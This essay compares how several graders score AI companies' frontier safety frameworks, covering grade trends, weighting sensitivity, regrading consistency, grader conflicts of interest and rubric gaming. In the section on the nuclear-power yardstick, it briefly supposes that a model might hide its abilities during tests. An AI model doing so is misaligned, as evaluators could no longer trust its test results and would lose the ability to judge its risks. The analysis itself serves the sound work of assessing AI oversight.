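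The complaint about thresholds is the most interesting for comparison because no company scored higher than Meta's first framework for describing thresholds in words. If SaferAI agreed with the panel about the new text, Meta would lose points there but gain some for covering a new category of risk. Meta may have good reasons to keep some details private, such as any that would help someone build a weapon, but it could publish the level of ability that triggers a safeguard without revealing them.

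The panel's C- doesn't reveal how these changes balance out, because reviewers didn't grade the old framework alongside the new one.

### The AI Safety Index from edition to edition

Framework grades in the index have risen a lot since its first edition in December 2024. The table compares the framework grades from that edition with the latest ones. It also shows companies' overall grades from the last three editions, but these grades cover much more than frameworks.

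| Company | Framework, 2024 | Framework, Summer 2026 | Overall, Summer 2025 | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | B- | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D- | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D- | C | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | C- | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D- | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | F | D | F |

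On the index's numerical scale, Anthropic's framework gained 1.4 points, OpenAI's 1.6 and Google DeepMind's 1.3. Meta gained 1.7 and xAI 1.0, but neither had a framework in 2024, so their gains came from publishing one for the first time.

Part of the rise may come from more lenient grading. Z.ai went from an F to a D- without publishing a framework, while OpenAI got a D- in 2024 for a framework with thresholds, tests and a powerful board. But reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient with everyone, since DeepSeek and Mistral AI also had no framework and both got an F in 2026.

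The reviewers and their evidence have also changed. Six experts graded the Summer 2025 edition, according to TIME. The Summer 2026 panel had seven members. Most had also reviewed the Winter 2025 edition, and the Future of Life Institute added Robert Trager. The full index had 33 indicators in Summer 2025, 35 in Winter 2025 and 37 in Summer 2026. The institute put the two indicators added in Summer 2026 in its domain on current harms, so they did not directly affect the framework grades.

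SaferAI's role also changed. In Summer 2025, the institute still imported SaferAI's ratings into the framework domain, along with its indicators and evidence, as Stelling and colleagues describe. Reviewers who see another group's percentages before grading may well give scores closer to them.

Overall grades are an even worse guide to whether a revision improved a framework. xAI's overall score fell from 1.23 in Summer 2025 to 0.65 a year later, although it published two new versions of its framework between those editions. Reviewers gave it a failing grade on current harms, citing reports that its chatbot Grok had mass-produced sexual images of children and that people had used it to undress others in photos. Those failures are serious, but they are little evidence of whether the revised framework was better than the draft.

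The Future of Life Institute's commentary is more useful than the trend in its letter grades. Its *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) found that some companies had "expanded their safety frameworks in promising ways". A year later, the institute described the latest frameworks as fuller but criticized their "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers. A reader who cared only about whether Anthropic would pause might therefore prefer its first framework to the one that earned a B-.

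## How far can the scores be trusted?

SaferAI scores Meta's framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%. Other graders put Google DeepMind ahead, some by a wide margin. On AI Lab Watch, a website where Stein-Perlman (2025) tracked what seven companies were doing about safety, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%.

| Grading | Google DeepMind | Meta | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2023 | 75% | 48% | Policy statements |
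| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | 20% | 5% | Actions, plans and disclosures |
| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025, overall | C (2.08) | D (1.10) | Safety work as a whole |
| SaferAI assessment, March 2026 | 20% | 21% | Commitments in the framework |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026, frameworks only | C | C- | The framework, with no fixed weights |

Stelling and colleagues say they counted only commitments, while other graders also considered things like safety research and model cards. Meta described in more detail how a model could cause a catastrophe and how it would watch for new risks after release, and Google DeepMind used wording that left it more discretion. Google DeepMind has complained that gradings like SaferAI's leave out much of its safety work.

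This explanation fits AI Lab Watch well. Google DeepMind got 26% for planning, the best score of the seven companies, and 13% for sharing information about risks. Meta got 0% for both. Some standards were also extremely demanding. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to prepare to protect their models from the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI massively speeds up research. Google DeepMind scored highest on that, with 5%. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, just before Google DeepMind published the version of its framework that SaferAI graded, so the two graders read different texts.

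The explanation works less well for the AI Safety Index. Its framework domain uses SaferAI's four indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, yet the panel preferred Google DeepMind. This may be because both companies had revised their frameworks by then, or because the reviewers cared more about Google DeepMind's strengths.

SaferAI's ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind is also very fragile, because a different mark on one important criterion could reverse it. For example, Google DeepMind would come out ahead if it got Meta's 50% instead of 10% for its policy on halting development. Meta's unrounded lead is about three quarters of a point. Meta gains 2.7 points on Google DeepMind for risk modelling and 1.7 for risk tolerance, but loses 2.5 for covering fewer known risks and almost two for weaker safeguards.

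### Changing the weights

SaferAI gives its four dimensions equal weight. To test how much this affects the overall scores, we left out one dimension at a time and averaged the other three. We calculated the results below from SaferAI's published scores, which are rounded.

| Company | All four | Without risk identification | Without risk analysis and evaluation | Without risk treatment | Without risk governance |
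|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3% | 37.0% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 29.3% |
| OpenAI | 33.3% | 33.7% | 35.0% | 31.7% | 32.7% |
| G42 | 24.3% | 26.7% | 26.3% | 24.3% | 19.7% |
| Meta | 21.3% | 20.7% | 19.3% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 20.5% | 20.0% | 20.3% | 18.3% | 23.3% |
| Microsoft | 18.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Amazon | 17.8% | 20.0% | 18.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| xAI | 16.0% | 14.0% | 14.3% | 19.7% | 16.0% |

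Governance scores affect the top of the ranking most. Without them, OpenAI passes Anthropic for first place, Meta ties with Google DeepMind, and G42 falls from third to fifth. Cutting governance's weight from 25% of the total to below about 19% is enough to put OpenAI first, if the other three dimensions stay equally weighted.

The middle of the ranking is unstable too. Microsoft passes Meta if risk identification doesn't count toward the score, and xAI moves from eighth to fifth if safeguards don't count.

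But in every version, Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places, and Magic, Naver and Cohere take the last three. OpenAI also scored higher in all four dimensions than every other company except Anthropic and G42, so no weighting of the dimensions could put any of the other nine above it.

### Would a second grading give the same marks?

Graders who agree on the weights can still disagree about how to score a passage. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp, and that reasonable people might choose different scores. Their reviewers checked scores that a colleague had already proposed, which catches mistakes but doesn't show how often two people would independently choose the same score. The paper's sections on method and limitations give no statistic for that.

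SaferAI's marks from July 2025 provide a rough substitute. The Future of Life Institute reproduces them in three sheets, *Risk Identification* (2025), *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and *Risk Governance* (2025). SaferAI graded the same Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta frameworks again for its March 2026 paper, so those companies' marks should have stayed much the same.

Comparing ten criteria for these three companies gives 30 pairs of marks. Twenty pairs are identical, and nine differ by one step on SaferAI's seven-step scale. In the remaining pair, OpenAI's mark for justifying which risks it leaves out rose two steps, from 10% to 50%. Anthropic's mark for its escalation procedures fell one step, from 75% to 50%.

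If those ten criteria are typical and the changes are unrelated, regrading a framework would usually move its total by about two points. The three companies' actual totals moved by a point or less. Either way, Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI means very little, but inconsistent marking is unlikely to explain OpenAI's nine-point lead over G42. Scores from two organisations grading separately would probably differ more than SaferAI's own repeat scores do.

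Larger changes can hide inside a stable total. Meta's score for risk identification fell from 33% to 23%. In July, Meta had 13% for classifying known risks, which counts for 40% of that dimension, and nothing for finding unknown ones. Its score for risk modelling, which makes up another 40%, must therefore have been about 70%:

(33% − 0.4 × 13%) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 70%

It is now 41%. The drop took almost three points off Meta's total, nearly four times Meta's current lead over Google DeepMind, but increases elsewhere made up for most of the loss. SaferAI may have become stricter or changed what it was looking for. Stelling and colleagues write that they keep their methodology fixed over time, but the July sheet has four criteria for finding unknown risks and the later paper has two.

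METR's list of provisions offers an outside check on SaferAI's scores. It names seven companies that describe how they draw out a model's full abilities, the same seven that SaferAI scored above 0% on that subject. The two organisations agree less on testing frequency. METR lists nine companies with a provision on it, but SaferAI gave three of them (OpenAI, Meta and Amazon) 0%, its mark for not mentioning a subject at all. SaferAI may have ignored vague wording that should have earned 10%, or the two may have meant different things by frequency.

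SaferAI's marks are much easier to check because it publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780, so OpenAI, for example, can look up why it got a 0% and dispute it. The AI Safety Index keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the reviewers disagree. They clearly do disagree sometimes. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the governance domain, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

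Letter grades can also make a tiny change look important. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the last two editions, and the 2026 report marks this with a downward arrow. The underlying score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the 2.3 boundary between the two grades. The 2.28 is listed as a C in the report's table but as a C+ in its text. Scores in the middle of the ranking were also close in Winter 2025, when the Future of Life Institute placed xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek fourth to seventh with scores between 1.17 and 1.02.

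### Who is doing the grading?

SaferAI grades companies against its own risk-management framework, as *Towards quantitative AI risk management* makes clear, so a company that manages risk well in some other way could score badly. SaferAI answers that its framework is based on established practice in other industries. Stelling and colleagues say that many of their criteria include practices that experts broadly supported in a 2023 survey, and that some resemble provisions in the European Code of Practice.

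The conflict of interest is more direct with G42, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third. SaferAI discloses this twice in the paper, so readers can discount the result, but they can't tell by how much. An outside group could settle this by regrading G42 with SaferAI's checklist, starting with the 90% marks for the risk committee and the external audits.

The groups of graders are also less independent than they look. In *Risk Tiers* (June 2025), Caputo, Campos and colleagues argued that companies should sort risks into categories based on expected harm and specify in advance how they will respond to each. The paper's fifteen authors include three of the six people behind the SaferAI assessment; Robert Trager, who later joined the index's panel; Jonas Schuett, who helped write the 2024 rubric; and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led the Leverhulme review. Such overlap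 is expected in a small field and doesn't make the graders wrong. But when several of these groups criticise companies for not defining acceptable risk, they are partly repeating a view their members already shared.

The Future of Life Institute says it chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But the institute campaigns on AI policy, and its choice of indicators reflects this. The "Information Sharing" indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Neither directly affects the framework grades, but both can affect a company's overall grade. Stein-Perlman disclosed that he worries about future AI causing an existential catastrophe.

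Nearly everyone who grades the frameworks is worried about AI, which is a reason to read their absolute judgements, such as "weak" or "inadequate", with some caution. It is less of a reason to doubt the rankings, since a grader who worries about AI in general has no obvious motive to favour Anthropic over Meta.

### xAI's Grok 4 and promises that nobody checks

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite the promise in its draft framework to share evaluation results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's abilities on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI published the final version in August, and those thresholds were gone.

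None of this lowers xAI's score directly, because SaferAI takes frameworks at face value. xAI got 75% for telling the public about its risks and 25% for sharing evaluation results. Even if SaferAI had cut both marks to zero because of Grok 4, xAI's total would have fallen by only about 0.6 points.

It's also harder than it seems to decide whether xAI broke its promise. If xAI was already working on Grok 4 in February, it could argue that the draft didn't apply to Grok 4, because the draft covered only later models. A grader who wanted to score conduct would have to settle questions like this for every company, often without access to the facts.

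A company can also keep a badly designed promise. SaferAI gives credit for a clear capability threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, and for outside audits even if the auditors lack the necessary expertise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect such problems without internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work.

A score can also understate how well a company manages risk, if the company does more than it writes down. SaferAI replies that it chose practices that companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means the written framework probably describes inadequate risk management, whatever happens inside the company. That is a reasonable standard for a public commitment, but it doesn't show that Anthropic, with 34%, is twice as safe as xAI, with 16%.

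The AI Safety Index allows some comparison between what companies say and what they do, because its "Risk Assessment" domain covers tests they have carried out.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
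| Mistral AI | F | F |

No two companies swap places between the columns, although there are several ties. So in the panel's judgement, companies with better frameworks also tend to test their models better. This is only weak evidence that framework grades are a good guide to practice. Reviewers who graded both domains may have let their opinion of a company in one influence their grade in the other, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies report.

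### Is nuclear power a fair yardstick?

A company could fairly object that a score of 34% makes the AI industry look negligent when it is just younger than nuclear power or aviation. Stelling and colleagues agree that low scores may be natural at this stage, but they deliberately set a high bar because investors, regulators and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other high-risk industries.

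They also argue that AI companies can't safely learn the way those industries did. Aviation became safer partly by studying crashes, but a catastrophe caused by AI might be irreversible. Unlike an aircraft engine, a model might also hide its abilities during tests. These are good reasons to want strong safeguards early, but they don't make the borrowed methods easier to apply, because some of those methods depend on accident records that AI companies don't have and hope never to collect.

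The objection is weaker for most individual criteria than for the benchmark as a whole. At least one company scored above zero on 62 of the 65 criteria, which means it had started to write something relevant. The three exceptions are stating a risk tolerance as a severity and a probability, justifying departures from other industries' norms, and promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, which has little to do with the age of the field.

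SaferAI took its standard from industries such as nuclear power and aviation but didn't grade any companies in them, so it's unclear whether a good nuclear operator or airline would get 95% or 60% for its published safety policy. If it would get 60%, Anthropic's 34% would look much better. The choice of standard affects the AI companies' ranking far less, since SaferAI applied the same one to all twelve.

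### Writing for the grader

SaferAI publishes its checklist with suggestions for improving each mark, which are as useful to a company that only wants a better score as to one that wants a better framework. In principle, a company could reach the peer ceiling of 54% by copying its competitors' text without changing anything it does. Stelling and colleagues recognise that public grading may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation.

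The rubric penalizes discretionary language, so a company needs firm promises to score well on most criteria. California can now fine large developers for breaking those promises. This offers some protection against gaming the rubric, at least where a promise is specific enough for someone to notice that the company has broken it.

Other criteria reward statements that commit a company to almost nothing. For example, xAI got 50% for "a strong tone from the top", based partly on its statement that it "seriously considers safety and security" and its warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. Those passages added about 0.4 points to xAI's score. Amazon would gain only slightly more by raising its mark for outside validation of its risk models from 25% to 50%, which would require finding independent experts and letting them examine its work.

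The AI Safety Index is harder to game because its reviewers can consult press reports and ignore a paragraph they find unconvincing. But a company that gets a C from the panel learns much less about which sentences or practices to change.
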